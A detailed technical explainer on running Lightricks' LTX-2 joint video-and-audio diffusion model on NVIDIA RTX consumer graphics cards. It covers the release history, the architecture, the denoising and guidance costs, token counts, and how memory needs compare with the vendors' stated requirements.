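# Running LTX-2 locally on NVIDIA RTX consumer GPUs

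## The January 2026 release and the terms needed to follow it

LTX-2 is an AI model that generates short video clips with matching speech, background noise and music from a text description or a starting picture. It comes from Lightricks, an Israeli software company best known for the photo-editing app Facetune. Most earlier open video models made silent clips, so anyone who wanted sound had to add it with a second model. *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical paper, describes a single network that generates video and sound together, with a larger part for the video and a smaller part for the sound.

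Lightricks had offered LTX-2 as an online service since October 2025. On 6 January 2026, during the CES electronics fair in Las Vegas, it released the model for anyone to download and run locally, meaning on their own computer. (Lightricks gives the date as 5 January in the licence.) Zeev Farbman, the company's co-founder and chief executive, said in GamesBeat's *Lightricks open sources LTX-2 AI audio and video generation model* that the model was "designed to run locally on consumer GPUs". GPUs are the processors on graphics cards.

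Lightricks was a little more careful on its own blog. In *LTX-2 Is Now Open Source*, Johnson wrote first of "modern consumer GPUs" and later of "high-end consumer GPUs". How much "high-end" narrows the claim depends on what a consumer graphics card is, and above all on how much memory it has.

### Graphics cards and their memory

A graphics card is a circuit board with its own processor, called a GPU, and memory. Games have to calculate the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, so engineers gave the GPU thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Running a neural network mostly involves multiplying very large tables of numbers, which is the same kind of work, so a GPU does it far faster than a computer's main processor.

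The card's own memory, or VRAM, sits beside the GPU, which can read it at about 1,800 gigabytes a second on an RTX 5090, NVIDIA's largest consumer card. The GPU reaches the computer's main memory, or system memory, through the card's slot, which carries about 60 gigabytes a second on the newest machines and half that on older ones. Reading 30 gigabytes therefore takes about a sixtieth of a second from VRAM and at least half a second from system memory. A model that fits in VRAM avoids the slower transfers through the slot. The owner of a desktop PC can usually add system memory later, but can't add VRAM to a card.

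NVIDIA sells its consumer cards under the name GeForce RTX. The first two digits of the model number give the generation, and newer generations can calculate with smaller number formats, which will matter later. These are some common desktop cards:

| Card | Generation | VRAM |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 30 Series (Ampere) | 12 GB (a later variant has 8 GB) |
| RTX 3090 | 30 Series (Ampere) | 24 GB |
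| RTX 4060 | 40 Series (Ada) | 8 GB |
| RTX 4070 | 40 Series (Ada) | 12 GB |
| RTX 4080 | 40 Series (Ada) | 16 GB |
| RTX 4090 | 40 Series (Ada) | 24 GB |
| RTX 5060 | 50 Series (Blackwell) | 8 GB |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 50 Series (Blackwell) | 8 or 16 GB |
| RTX 5070 | 50 Series (Blackwell) | 12 GB |
| RTX 5070 Ti, RTX 5080 | 50 Series (Blackwell) | 16 GB |
| RTX 5090 | 50 Series (Blackwell) | 32 GB |

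Consumer GPUs vary fourfold in memory, and newer cards do not always have more. The RTX 3090, released in 2020, has 50% more memory than the RTX 5080, released in 2025. Laptop cards can also have less memory than desktop cards of the same name. The laptop RTX 5090, for example, has 24 GB.

### Weights, checkpoints and diffusion

A neural network computes its output using a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them little by little until the network does its task well. LTX-2 has about 19 billion weights, with 14 billion in the video part and 5 billion in the audio part.

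A checkpoint is a file that holds a model's weights. The main checkpoint for a later version of the model is a single 46.1 GB file, according to the *LTX-2.3* file list on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. That version has about 22 billion weights, and the standard format, BF16, uses two bytes for each, which makes about 44 GB. The January model's 19 billion weights take up 38 GB in the same format, more than any card in the table can hold. Much of what NVIDIA and others did for LTX-2 was meant to get around this memory limit.

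LTX-2 is a diffusion model, not a language model like those behind chatbots. Lightricks told GamesBeat that it is closer to OpenAI's Sora or Google's Veo, two video generators that are also diffusion models but that their makers offer only as online services. To train a diffusion model, developers mix random noise into real clips and adjust the network until it is good at identifying the noise. To make a new clip, the program starts from pure noise and has the network remove some of it in each round until a clean result remains. Each round is called a denoising step. The user's text goes into every step and steers the result towards what the text describes.

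The network works on latents, a compressed form of the video and sound, because there are too many pixels to process directly. A separate component, the VAE, turns the finished latents back into frames and audio. LTX-2 removes noise from the video and audio latents at the same time, and at every layer of the network, the video and audio parts use information from each other. HaCohen and colleagues give the example of an object hitting something, where the sound has to occur at the moment of impact. A second model that adds sound afterwards can use only the finished video.

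Each denoising step is a full pass through the model's billions of weights, so the number of steps largely determines how long a clip takes to generate. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide For LTX-2 In ComfyUI* recommends 20 steps for the full model. Lightricks also trained a distilled model, which is meant to produce a similar result in eight steps.

### ComfyUI

Most people who run LTX-2 at home use ComfyUI, an open-source program for generating images and video. The user builds a workflow by connecting boxes called nodes. One node loads the checkpoint, another turns the prompt into numbers, another runs the denoising steps, and another decodes the latents and saves the file. Users can share workflows, so a beginner can open someone else's, change the prompt and press run. ComfyUI has also had a simpler screen, App View, since March 2026. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Brings RTX-Acceleration To ComfyUI For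 Faster AI Video Gen* describes it as having only a prompt, a few settings and a button.

Some ComfyUI nodes send the job to a company's servers and fetch the result instead of computing it on the user's own GPU. LTX-2 was first available in ComfyUI this way, before the weights were public. ComfyUI offered the online service's Fast and Pro versions, with clips of 6, 8 or 10 seconds at up to 4K. A clip made "with LTX-2 in ComfyUI" in 2025 therefore does not show what a home PC can do.

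### What Lightricks published

Johnson's January announcement listed the weights, a set of LoRAs and the training code. A LoRA is a small add-on file that adapts a model to a particular style, subject or kind of control. The LoRAs released with LTX-2 control camera movement or make a new clip follow the depth, outlines or body poses of an existing one. Users can make their own with the training code. Lightricks' *LTX-2 Model Card* says training a LoRA for a motion, a style or a person's likeness takes under an hour "in many settings".

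The same model card lists these checkpoints:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| ltx-2-19b-dev | The full model in BF16, which users can train further |
| ltx-2-19b-dev-fp8 | The full model in FP8, an 8-bit format |
| ltx-2-19b-dev-fp4 | The full model in NVFP4, a 4-bit format |
| ltx-2-19b-distilled | The distilled model, for 8 steps |
| ltx-2-19b-distilled-lora-384 | The distillation as a LoRA, to add to the full model |
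| ltx-2-spatial-upscaler-x2-1.0 | An upscaler that doubles the width and height of the latents |
| ltx-2-temporal-upscaler-x2-1.0 | An upscaler that doubles the frame rate |

Lightricks calls all this open source. The weights are free to download, but the licence sets conditions, including a paid agreement for larger companies.

ComfyUI supported LTX-2 from the first day, but only in its nightly version, the daily build that developers put out before a proper release. The desktop application was to follow "soon". One reader posted an error message in the comments under ComfyUI's announcement. Part of the data was in system memory and the rest was on the graphics card, and the program could not combine the two.

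The first distilled checkpoints had a less visible fault: they contained the wrong video VAE. Jukka Seppänen, a ComfyUI developer who repackages LTX-2's files for other users, found the error on 13 January, a week after the release. Seppänen (2026) wrote in *LTXV2 comfy* that the correct VAE "should provide much higher detail". Judgments of the distilled model's picture quality from that first week are therefore unreliable.

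### What NVIDIA claimed, and what it had ready

NVIDIA published its own announcement at CES. It covered many products, and LTX-2 was the centrepiece of the part about video. NVIDIA made five claims there that bear on running the model at home:

- Generation is up to three times as fast, if the card is from the RTX 50 Series and the model is in NVFP4. With FP8 it is twice as fast.
- The same changes cut the VRAM that a model needs, by 60% with NVFP4 and 40% with FP8.
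- LTX-2 generates up to 20 seconds of 4K video, and a new NVIDIA pipeline can upscale clips to 4K "in just seconds". (4K means about 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, four times as many as ordinary full HD.)
- The results "stand toe-to-toe with leading cloud-based models".
- With weight streaming, which moves parts of a model into system memory when VRAM runs out, mid-range RTX cards can run larger models than they could before.

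The third item combines 4K generation with upscaling. A model that generates 4K frames has to produce all the detail in them, whereas an upscaler enlarges frames that already exist. Johnson claimed outright that LTX-2 generates video at "native 4K resolution" and up to 50 frames a second. ComfyUI put NVIDIA's figures and the comparison with online services into one sentence, and promised "cloud-class 4K video locally".

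Only part of the release was available on 6 January. Users could download the weights, including the FP8 and NVFP4 versions, and update ComfyUI to get the faster code and improved weight streaming. NVIDIA promised ComfyUI users the 4K upscaler "next month", along with the complete video workflow, in which an artist lays out a scene in the 3D program Blender, turns it into still images and has LTX-2 animate between them. So in January users could run the model, but they lacked the pipeline needed to test the headline claim of 4K video on a PC at three times the speed.

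NVIDIA announced the upscaler, RTX Video Super Resolution, at the GDC games conference in March, as GamesBeat's *Nvidia and ComfyUI streamline local AI video generation for game devs* reported. NVIDIA also announced NVFP4 and FP8 files for the next version of LTX at the conference.

### Versions

The name LTX-2 has covered several models, and claims about one may not hold for another. The October 2025 service is the easiest to confuse with the later download. Lightricks advertised that the service could generate clips in less time than they took to play. Johnson's *Introducing LTX-2* attributed that speed to "a multi-GPU inference stack", meaning several processors working on one job, so a single card at home is unlikely to match it. The downloadable weights came out in January 2026. Johnson's post had given that date in one paragraph and late November 2025 in another.

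Lightricks is splitting off its video-model business as a separate company, LTX, led by Farbman. Globes' *Lightricks spinoff uses video to train robots* (2026) reported in August that Lightricks expected to complete the split by the end of the year, if the Israeli tax authority approves. Recent documentation already uses the LTX name.

As of early December 2026, LTX-2.5 is the newest version. LTX's *API Changelog*, which records changes to the online service, lists new resolutions and editing tools since August but no newer generation model. The latest entry, LTX's *December 4, 2026* (2026), adds a way to edit single frames and carry the change through a shot. An entry of 16 August is headed "LTX-2 removal". Copies of the weights that people downloaded in January still work, whatever LTX removes from its own servers.

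- 23 October 2025: LTX-2 opens as an online service. Lightricks advertises a six-second clip in five seconds, as SiliconANGLE's *Lightricks hits the accelerator, generating video clips in just five seconds* (2025) reported.
- 6 January 2026: Lightricks releases the weights of LTX-2, with 19 billion parameters and clips of up to 20 seconds.
- 5 March 2026: LTX-2.3 follows, with a new VAE for sharper detail, cleaner sound and upright video for phones. Farbman, in *LTX-2.3 and LTX Desktop*, counted nearly five million downloads since January. In the press release, Farbman, in *LTX 2.3 Offers Creative Intelligence Without The Cloud Costs*, wrote of "consumer-grade GPUs", this time without "high-end".
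- 11 August 2026: LTX-2.5 comes out with 22 billion parameters and, as ComfyUI Wiki's *LTX-2.5* notes, ComfyUI workflows on the first day. It can generate several connected shots in one go, where earlier versions made a single continuous one.

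## How LTX-2 makes a clip, and how much computing that takes

Suppose a user asks LTX-2 for a five-second clip of a blacksmith striking a horseshoe and saying "nearly done". At 24 frames a second, the clip has 121 frames. The program turns the prompt into numbers, denoises the video and audio latents together, then decodes them into pictures and a soundtrack. Denoising time depends mostly on the size of the video latents and how many times the network runs.

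### Turning the prompt into numbers

LTX-2 processes the prompt with a separate network, the text encoder. This is Gemma 3 12B, a Google language model with 12 billion weights of its own. Gemma would normally write a reply, but here it only processes the prompt. LTX-2 combines the numbers that all of Gemma's layers compute, instead of taking only the last layer's, because the early layers hold more about how words sound and the later ones more about what they mean. HaCohen and colleagues describe combining the layers as critical for accurate speech.

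Gemma processes a sentence from left to right, so its numbers for "blacksmith" cannot reflect the words after it. Two smaller networks, called connectors, make up for this by relating every word to every other word. One prepares the prompt for the video part of the model and the other for the audio part. The connectors also add extra positions that can carry information about the whole prompt. HaCohen and colleagues call these "thinking tokens", but they involve no step-by-step reasoning.

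All of this happens once per prompt. Gemma takes up memory and time to load, but the denoising steps don't run it again.

### Two streams that exchange information

The main network is a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots. A transformer works on small pieces of data called tokens, and an operation called attention combines information from different tokens. A chatbot's tokens are words or parts of words, while in LTX-2 a video token covers a small square of the picture for a fraction of a second, and an audio token covers about a twenty-fifth of a second of sound.

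The network has 48 layers, or blocks. Each block performs four operations, in this order:

1. Self-attention relates the video tokens to one another, and the audio tokens to one another.
2. Text cross-attention brings in the prompt.
3. Audio-visual cross-attention lets video tokens draw on audio tokens, and audio tokens on video tokens.
4. A feed-forward network processes each token by itself.

For the third operation, the tokens carry their position in time but not their position in the frame. The network can therefore line up the hammer blow with the clang, but it has to infer from the picture where the sound comes from. HaCohen and colleagues mapped which parts of the picture the audio tokens drew on most. The maps followed a moving car, and in a conversation they shifted from one speaker to the other. But they also report that in scenes with several speakers, the model sometimes gives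 a line to the wrong character.

HaCohen and colleagues give 14 billion weights for video and 5 billion for audio in the paper's abstract and description of the architecture, but 13 billion and 3 billion in the conclusion. The first pair is more likely to be right for the released model, because it adds up to the 19 billion in the checkpoint names and matches the documentation for the model's code, Lightricks' *LTX-Core*. The conclusion describes the 13 billion as an existing video model that Lightricks extended, so the layers that connect the two streams may explain part of the difference.

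The audio stream adds very little computing, because five seconds of sound make only about 126 tokens, while the video has thousands. Its 5 billion weights still take up memory, so it affects VRAM use much more than generation time.

### The denoising loop

HaCohen, Chiprut and colleagues (2025), in *LTX-Video*, set out the denoising method for an earlier, silent model, and Lightricks trained LTX-2 in the same way. In training, the mix of clean latents and noise follows this formula:

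$$z_t = (1 - t)\,z_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

Here $z_0$ stands for the clean latents, $\varepsilon$ for the noise, and $t$ for the noise level, from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to predict the difference between noise and clean latents, $v = \varepsilon - z_0$. Each denoising step then moves the latents a little way in the opposite direction:

$$z_{t-\Delta t} = z_t - \Delta t \, v$$

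With a perfect prediction, one step would be enough, because subtracting $t\,v$ from $z_t$ leaves exactly $z_0$. But at the start the latents are only noise, and many different blacksmiths would fit the prompt, so the network's best prediction is a blurry average of them. A small step in that direction makes the latents slightly clearer, so the next prediction can be more definite.

If the user supplies a starting picture, the program encodes it, replaces the first frame's noise with the encoded picture, and marks that frame's tokens as almost noise-free. The network then generates the other frames to be consistent with it.

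### Decoding the picture and the sound

When the loop ends, the video VAE turns the video latents into frames. The audio VAE produces a stereo spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment in each of the two channels. Another network, the vocoder, then turns the spectrogram into a sound wave.

The spectrograms come from audio with 16,000 samples a second, which can hold frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. The vocoder produces 24,000 samples a second, enough for 12,000 hertz, so it has to fill in the frequencies between 8,000 and 12,000 hertz. Young people can hear up to about 20,000 hertz, so a hammer's metallic ring will lack some of its brightness.

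### Why the compression matters most

Lightricks compresses video much more than other video model developers did. Each token in LTX-Video represents a block 32 pixels wide, 32 pixels high and 8 frames long, or 8,192 pixels in total. In the models that HaCohen and colleagues compared it with, a token represented 1,024 or 2,048 pixels. The VAE reduces the block's 24,576 colour values (red, green and blue for each pixel) to 128 numbers, a compression of 192 to 1.

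LTX-2 kept this scheme. According to Lightricks's code documentation, the latents have a thirty-second of the video's width and height, and $1 + (F - 1)/8$ latent frames for $F$ video frames. The extra 1 is there because the VAE encodes the first frame separately. This lets a single picture serve as a one-frame video, which is useful for training on images and for starting a clip from an image.

This limits which sizes are valid. Width and height must be multiples of 32, or part of a block would extend past the edge of the frame. The number of frames must be one more than a multiple of 8, such as 97, 105, 113 or 121. The usual video heights of 720, 1,080 and 2,160 aren't divisible by 32, so workflows use 704, 1,088 and 2,176 instead. For other sizes, Lightricks recommends padding the input up to a valid size and cropping the result.

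The 121 frames of the blacksmith clip make 16 latent frames. At 1280×704, each latent frame has 40 × 22 tokens, so the whole clip has 16 × 40 × 22 = 14,080. The same calculation gives these numbers for other sizes:

| Frame size | Tokens for 121 frames | Pairs of tokens | Estimated computing for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960×544 | 8,160 | 67 million | 0.5 |
| 1280×704 | 14,080 | 198 million | 1 |
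| 1920×1088 | 32,640 | 1.07 billion | 3.2 |
| 3840×2176 | 130,560 | 17 billion | 31 |

The number of pairs matters because self-attention compares every token with every other. Doubling the tokens in a clip quadruples the computing for self-attention but only doubles it for the rest of the network, which handles tokens one at a time. The last column is a rough estimate of the total computing for the video stream, with 1280×704 set to 1. It assumes 14 billion weights and 48 blocks that use 4,096 numbers per token. On those assumptions, self-attention makes up a little over a quarter of the work at 1280×704 and almost four fifths at 4K.

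A 4K clip has about nine times as many tokens as a 720p clip of the same length, but one pass takes about 31 times as much computing. Longer clips and higher frame rates add tokens too. A clip at the advertised limits of 4K, 50 frames a second and 20 seconds would have 1,001 frames and more than a million tokens, 73 times as many as the five-second 720p clip.

Without LTX-2's strong compression, even 720p video would be hard to generate on a home PC. At 1,024 pixels per token, the blacksmith clip at 1280×704 would have more than 100,000 tokens, and nearly 60 times as many token pairs as it has with LTX-2's compression.

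A VAE can't store fine details such as every eyelash or thread in 128 numbers per block, so the decoder has to invent plausible texture. HaCohen and colleagues found that ordinary training methods failed at this level of compression when a clip combined fast motion with intricate detail. They retrained the LTX-Video decoder to do the last denoising step directly in pixels. In an internal survey, viewers strongly preferred the result, especially in clips with a lot of movement.

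### Guidance and its cost

A diffusion model that runs on the prompt alone often follows it only loosely. The usual remedy is guidance (CFG). The program runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference. LTX-2 can do the same with the link between picture and sound. The formula that HaCohen and colleagues give for each stream is:

$$\hat{M}(x,t,m) = M(x,t,m) + s_t\,[M(x,t,m) - M(x,\varnothing,m)] + s_m\,[M(x,t,m) - M(x,t,\varnothing)]$$

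$M$ is the network's prediction, $x$ the current latents of the stream, $t$ now the text and $m$ the information from the other stream. $\varnothing$ means that the program leaves that input out. The first bracket is therefore the difference the text makes, and $s_t$ sets how much to amplify it. The second is the difference the sound makes to the picture, or the picture to the sound, and $s_m$ sets how much to amplify that. HaCohen and colleagues set both $s_t$ and $s_m$ to 3 in the video stream. In the audio stream, they set $s_t$ to 7 and $s_m$ to 3. They observed that a higher $s_m$ improved the timing between picture and sound.

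The formula contains three predictions, so each step needs three passes through the network. An optional ComfyUI node called MultimodalGuider makes up to four passes per step, according to LTX. The fourth uses a deliberately damaged version of the network, and steering away from its output reduces visual faults such as rigid objects breaking up.

In practice, the program usually runs a negative prompt instead of no text at all. This is a list of things to avoid, such as "blurry, cartoon". The CFG setting in ComfyUI and similar programs also counts differently from $s_t$ in the paper:

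$$\text{result} = \text{prompt} + (\text{CFG} - 1) \times (\text{prompt} - \text{negative prompt})$$

At CFG 1.0, the second part is multiplied by zero, so the negative prompt has no effect and the program can skip that pass. A CFG of 3 corresponds to an $s_t$ of 2, although Lightricks recommends the same values for its software, 3 and 7, that HaCohen and colleagues give in the paper.

### Small first, then large

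Every pass takes a lot of computing at high resolution, so LTX-2 usually does most of its denoising at low resolution. HaCohen and colleagues describe three stages. The model first generates a version of about 0.5 megapixels, which determines the composition, the movement and the timing of the sound. A small separate network then enlarges the video latents. Finally, the main model refines the enlarged latents in overlapping tiles, each covering part of the frame and part of the clip, and the program blends the tiles before decoding.

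Tiles save memory, and they also save computing because tokens in different tiles don't attend to one another. Four equal tiles without overlap would have a quarter as many token pairs in total as the full frame. Because the tiles are processed separately, the low-resolution version has to keep the whole picture consistent.

HaCohen and colleagues describe this as a way to reach 1080p and give no method for 4K, though Lightricks advertised "native 4K" in January. NVIDIA wrote in its January guide that LTX-2's quality is typically highest at 1080p.

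Home users get a simpler version of the scheme. LTX's *Custom Workflows for More Control*, a guide to ComfyUI for LTX-2.3, describes running one stage at 960×544 (0.52 megapixels), doubling the width and height, and running a second stage at about 1920×1088. It mentions tiles only for VAE decoding. According to Hugging Face's documentation for its Diffusers software, the final dimensions must be multiples of 64 because the first stage runs at half the final width and height.

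### The distilled model

The distilled model takes its eight steps in the first stage, and three more in the second.

In a copy of the code that Hugging Face user salmankhanpm uploaded, the first stage starts at a noise level of 1.0, and its eight steps lower that to 0.994, 0.988, 0.981, 0.975, 0.909, 0.725, 0.422 and finally 0. The latents are therefore still more than 90% noise throughout the first five steps, when the overall composition takes shape. The second stage mixes noise back into the enlarged latents until they are 91% noise, then repeats the last three steps. This keeps the layout and movement of the first version, but the model generates most of the detail again.

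The second stage probably takes three steps, though some of Lightricks' own pages disagree on the number. The ComfyUI guide gives three, while *LTX-2 Pipelines* and *How to Run a Video Generation Model Locally* both give four. In *kabapaste workflow*, a ComfyUI file that a user shared, the second stage has four noise levels (0.909375, 0.725, 0.421875 and 0). Each step goes from one level to the next, which makes three steps.

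The distilled model runs at CFG 1.0, which means without guidance. LTX says guidance is "baked into the distillation process". The model learned to produce results that already follow the prompt more closely, so applying guidance again can oversaturate or distort the picture, and it would double the number of passes. LTX advises anyone who wants to experiment to keep CFG between 1.0 and 1.5.

Running at CFG 1 also makes the negative prompt useless, and the documentation is misleading about this. LTX's ComfyUI guide supplies a negative prompt ("pc game, console game, video game, cartoon, childish, ugly") and suggests adding terms to it when something unwanted appears, even though both stages in the guide run at CFG 1. The sample code in Lightricks' *LTX 2.5 Diffusers* also passes a negative prompt to the unguided model. To avoid a cartoonish look, a user has to describe the wanted look in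 the main prompt, or raise the CFG and accept a slower run.

### How many passes a clip really takes

When ComfyUI first supported LTX-2, it listed separate templates for the full and distilled models. The full model can make several passes per step, so the number of steps in the settings can be far below the number of passes. At NVIDIA's recommended 20 steps, the full model makes 40 passes with an ordinary negative prompt and 80 with all four kinds of pass. The second stage's three steps run without guidance in either case.

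The default template for LTX-2.3 is easy to misread because it loads the full model's checkpoint, which has "dev" in its name, but adds the distillation as a LoRA. The run then takes 11 unguided steps (eight plus three), with one pass per step.

Each pass in the second stage takes more computing than one in the first, because the second stage has four times as many tokens. This table applies the earlier estimate to a five-second clip at 1920×1088. One unit is the computing needed for one pass at 1280×704.

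| Type of run | Passes | Estimated computing |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 8 + 3 steps | 11 | 14 |
| Full model, 20 steps with a negative prompt, then 3 | 43 | 30 |
| Full model, 20 steps with all guidance, then 3 | 83 | 50 |
| Full model, 40 steps with all guidance, then 3 | 163 | 91 |
| Full model, 20 steps with a negative prompt, all at 1920×1088 | 40 | 127 |

The 40-step run follows the example settings in Lightricks' Python software. The distilled run takes about a quarter as many passes as the 20-step run with a negative prompt, but almost half the computing, because both end with the same three compute-heavy steps, which account for about 70% of the distilled run's total. Starting at low resolution saves even more computing than distillation does. The last run in the table has fewer passes than the second but takes about four times as much computing.

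### The test on a data-centre card

HaCohen and colleagues compared LTX-2's speed with that of Wan 2.2-14B, an open model that generates silent video. Both ran on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre card, with 121 frames at 720p and a CFG of 1. Each denoising step took 1.22 seconds for LTX-2 and 22.30 seconds for Wan, so LTX-2 was about 18 times as fast, even though it has 5 billion more weights and also generates sound. HaCohen and colleagues say the gap widens with higher resolutions and longer clips. They credit LTX-2's compressed latents, which fits the fact that attention computation grows with the square of the number of tokens.

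This is good evidence that the design is efficient, but much weaker evidence about its speed on a home PC. An H100 commonly has 80 GB of memory, so the whole 38 GB model fits. No GeForce card has enough memory to hold it in the same format. If a home PC has to fetch weights from system memory, the time per step also depends on how fast they arrive.

The time per step also doesn't account for how many steps each model needs for a good result. At 1.22 seconds per step, the distilled model's first eight steps would take about 10 seconds at 720p on the H100. Twenty steps with a negative prompt, which doubles the time per step, would take about 49 seconds. Loading the model, encoding the prompt and decoding the result take additional time. The comparison measures only the two models' speed, so their picture quality needs separate tests.

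### What changed in LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5

Both later versions have about 3 billion more weights than January's model. In LTX-2.5, most of the increase seems to be outside the transformer, the part that runs at every step. *LTX 2.5 Diffusers NVFP4*, a repackaged version of the model, lists the original transformer at 37.98 GB in BF16, or about 19 billion weights. The connectors, which prepare the prompt and run only once, add about 3 billion. If that is right, a denoising pass in LTX-2.5 takes about as much computing as in January's model.

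LTX-2.3 still uses Gemma 3 12B as its text encoder. LTX-2.5 uses a version of the newer Gemma 4 12B, as ComfyUI Wiki reported, and can choose a clip's length from the prompt. According to LTX's *PyTorch API*, the rules for frame sizes and frame counts are unchanged, so the token counts above apply to LTX-2.5 too. LTX-2.5 also has a second, optional video decoder, which is itself a diffusion model and needs extra memory at the end of the run.

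## How much memory the model needs, and which graphics cards have it

Lightricks gives 32 GB of VRAM as the minimum for running LTX-2, while NVIDIA publishes settings for cards with as little as 8 GB. The figures differ because Lightricks assumes the card holds the whole network during denoising, whereas NVIDIA assumes ComfyUI can keep part of it in system memory.

### The size of each part

The transformer is the largest part of the model, at 38 GB in BF16. Kijai's 8-bit version of the transformer alone (*ltx-2-19b-dev_Q8_0.gguf*) is 20.4 GB, and DeepBeepMeep's 4-bit version (*Upload ltx-2-19b-dev-fp4_diffusion_model.safetensors*) is 14.5 GB.

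Gemma, the text encoder, needs about 24 GB in BF16. The blogger codeshrew (2026), who ran the distilled model on an RTX 3090, used an 8.8 GB compressed version of Gemma. Remudl's *ltx-vae*, a BF16 copy of the original video VAE, is 2.28 GB.

| Part | Size in BF16 | Smaller versions | When the program uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 38 GB | 20.4 GB (8-bit), 14.5 GB (4-bit) | At every denoising step |
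| Text encoder | about 24 GB | 8.8 GB | Once, before denoising |
| Connectors, audio VAE and vocoder | about 3 GB | | Before and after denoising |
| Video VAE | 2.3 GB | | After denoising, and before it if there is a starting picture |
| Latent upscaler | about 1 GB | | Between the two stages |

The parts add up to about 68 GB in BF16. With the 8-bit transformer and the compressed text encoder, they come to about 36 GB, which is still slightly more than an RTX 5090 has.

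A gigabyte of VRAM is a little larger than a gigabyte of file size. Card makers count 1,073,741,824 bytes as a gigabyte, while Hugging Face counts a billion. A 16 GB card therefore has room for 17.2 GB of files, a 24 GB card for 25.8 GB and a 32 GB card for 34.4 GB.

### The checkpoint files

A checkpoint for the January model contains everything in the table except the text encoder and the upscaler. When Lightricks replaced the distilled checkpoints that had the wrong video VAE, ofirbibi recorded the new sizes as 43.3 GB for BF16 (*Updated Distilled model (bf16) to checkpoint with correct VAE*) and 27.1 GB for FP8 (*Updated Distilled model (fp8) to checkpoint with correct VAE*). Each corrected file is about 49 MB smaller than the faulty one, so anyone with an early download can check its size to see which version they have. The faulty BF16 file is 43,333,932,124 bytes, and the faulty FP8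 file is 27,127,589,812 bytes.

codeshrew gives 40.3 GB for the BF16 file. That is the same file measured in the card makers' larger gigabytes. But codeshrew's 27.1 GB for FP8 is in ordinary gigabytes, so the 33% saving calculated from the two figures is too low. FP8 makes the checkpoint 37% smaller. It doesn't halve the file because some of the weights stay in 16 bits.

The distilled model has as many weights as the full one, so they take up the same space. jacobitterman, in *ltx-2-19b-dev-fp8.safetensors*, lists the full model's FP8 checkpoint at 27.1 GB too. But LTX recommends the distilled model for smaller cards because of its "lower memory footprint". Any saving has to come from running without guidance, which adds a pass without the prompt. Programs can process the two passes side by side, which takes about twice the working memory of a single pass. A two-stage run of the full model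 also uses the distillation LoRA, which jacobitterman, in *ltx-2-19b-distilled-lora-384.safetensors*, lists as a further 7.67 GB download.

Later versions are larger. The FP8 checkpoints in Lightricks' *LTX-2.3-fp8* are 29.1 GB for the full model and 29.5 GB for the distilled one.

Lightricks split LTX-2.5 into separate files. *LTX-2.5 serving bundle*, a copy of the official files, includes the transformer in BF16 (42.02 GB) and NVFP4 (18.72 GB). The BF16 text encoder takes another 26.26 GB. ComfyUI users can load much less. *LTX-2.5 render subset* contains the five files that one ComfyUI workflow loads. These total 39.71 GB, including an 8-bit transformer (21.50 GB) and an 8-bit text encoder (15.37 GB).

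### What has to be on the card at once

The program doesn't need all these parts in VRAM at the same time. The text encoder finishes before denoising starts, and its output takes up very little space, so the program can move the encoder to system memory before loading the transformer. It can load the VAE after the last denoising step. Peak VRAM use therefore depends on the most demanding phase, not on the total size of the files.

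LTX's low-VRAM guide describes how the software can free the first stage's model before it loads the upscaler, so the two don't have to be in GPU memory together. However, LTX's *Hardware Guide for AI Video Models* lists the checkpoint, the upscaler and the distillation LoRA for LTX-2.3 and claims that they "must fit in GPU memory at once". The FP8 version would then need more than 37 GB, yet the same guide calls 24 GB "comfortable" for the same job a few lines later.

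Even the transformer doesn't have to fit entirely in the card's memory. Its 48 blocks run one after another, so weight streaming can load blocks from system memory as they are needed, though this is slower.

The card also needs working memory for the clip. The latents for 121 frames at 1280×704 take up less than 4 MB, but inside the transformer each token grows from 128 numbers to about 4,096. One copy of all the tokens then takes about 115 MB at 1280×704 and 267 MB at 1920×1088. The transformer needs several copies at once, some with more numbers per token.

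Decoding can take even more memory. At 1920×1088, the finished frames of a five-second clip take up 1.5 GB when stored as 16-bit numbers, and the decoder needs additional memory for its intermediate results. If a run fails during decoding, LTX recommends using more, smaller tiles.

LTX estimates that 1080p takes about 2.25 times as much memory as 720p, and 4K about four times as much as 1080p. It also says that doubling the number of frames doubles the memory. These ratios make sense for working memory, but the model's weights stay the same size whatever the clip's resolution or length. NVIDIA suggests saving memory by generating scenes with little movement at 15 frames a second, which cuts a four-second clip from 97 frames to about 60.

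NVIDIA and LTX both make mistakes in their advice on memory. LTX's hardware guide says that each jump between valid frame counts (9, 17, 25 and so on up to 121) "roughly doubles memory", but going from 113 to 121 frames only increases the number of latent frames from 15 to 16, or about 7%. More denoising steps shouldn't use more memory, because the program replaces the latents after each step, but both companies say they do.

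According to NVIDIA, a four-second clip at 720p and 24 frames a second fits in the RTX 5090's 32 GB of VRAM, but an eight-second clip needs more. NVIDIA doesn't specify whether denoising or decoding exceeds the limit.

### The official requirements

LTX's *System Requirements* for LTX-2.3 and for LTX-2.5 both give a minimum of 32 GB of VRAM and recommend an A100 with 80 GB or an H100, which are data-centre cards. The company's blog guides give several other figures, and the launch material for LTX-2.5 gave a lower minimum. The day after the release, van Weelie (2026) reported in *LTX releases LTX-2.5* that LTX "states a minimum requirement of 16GB of VRAM".

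The table lists these statements by date. Some of the LTX pages have no date, so they are listed by the model version they describe.

| Version and date | Source | Stated VRAM |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2, January 2026 | NVIDIA's quick start guide | Settings for 8–16 GB and for 24 GB or more |
| LTX-2 | LTX's guide to consumer GPUs | 16–24 GB for quantized versions, 32 GB for the full BF16 model |
| LTX-2.3, from March 2026 | LTX's system requirements | 32 GB minimum, A100 or H100 recommended |
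| LTX-2.3 | LTX's low-VRAM guide | 32 GB for the distilled model in FP8, 80 GB for the full two-stage version |
| LTX-2.3 | LTX's hardware guide | 16 GB for previews, 24–32 GB for finished clips |
| LTX-2.5, August 2026 | Launch material | 16 GB minimum |
| LTX-2.5 | LTX's system requirements | 32 GB minimum, A100 or H100 recommended |
| LTX-2.5 | LTX's low-VRAM guide | 32 GB minimum, anything less "unsupported" |

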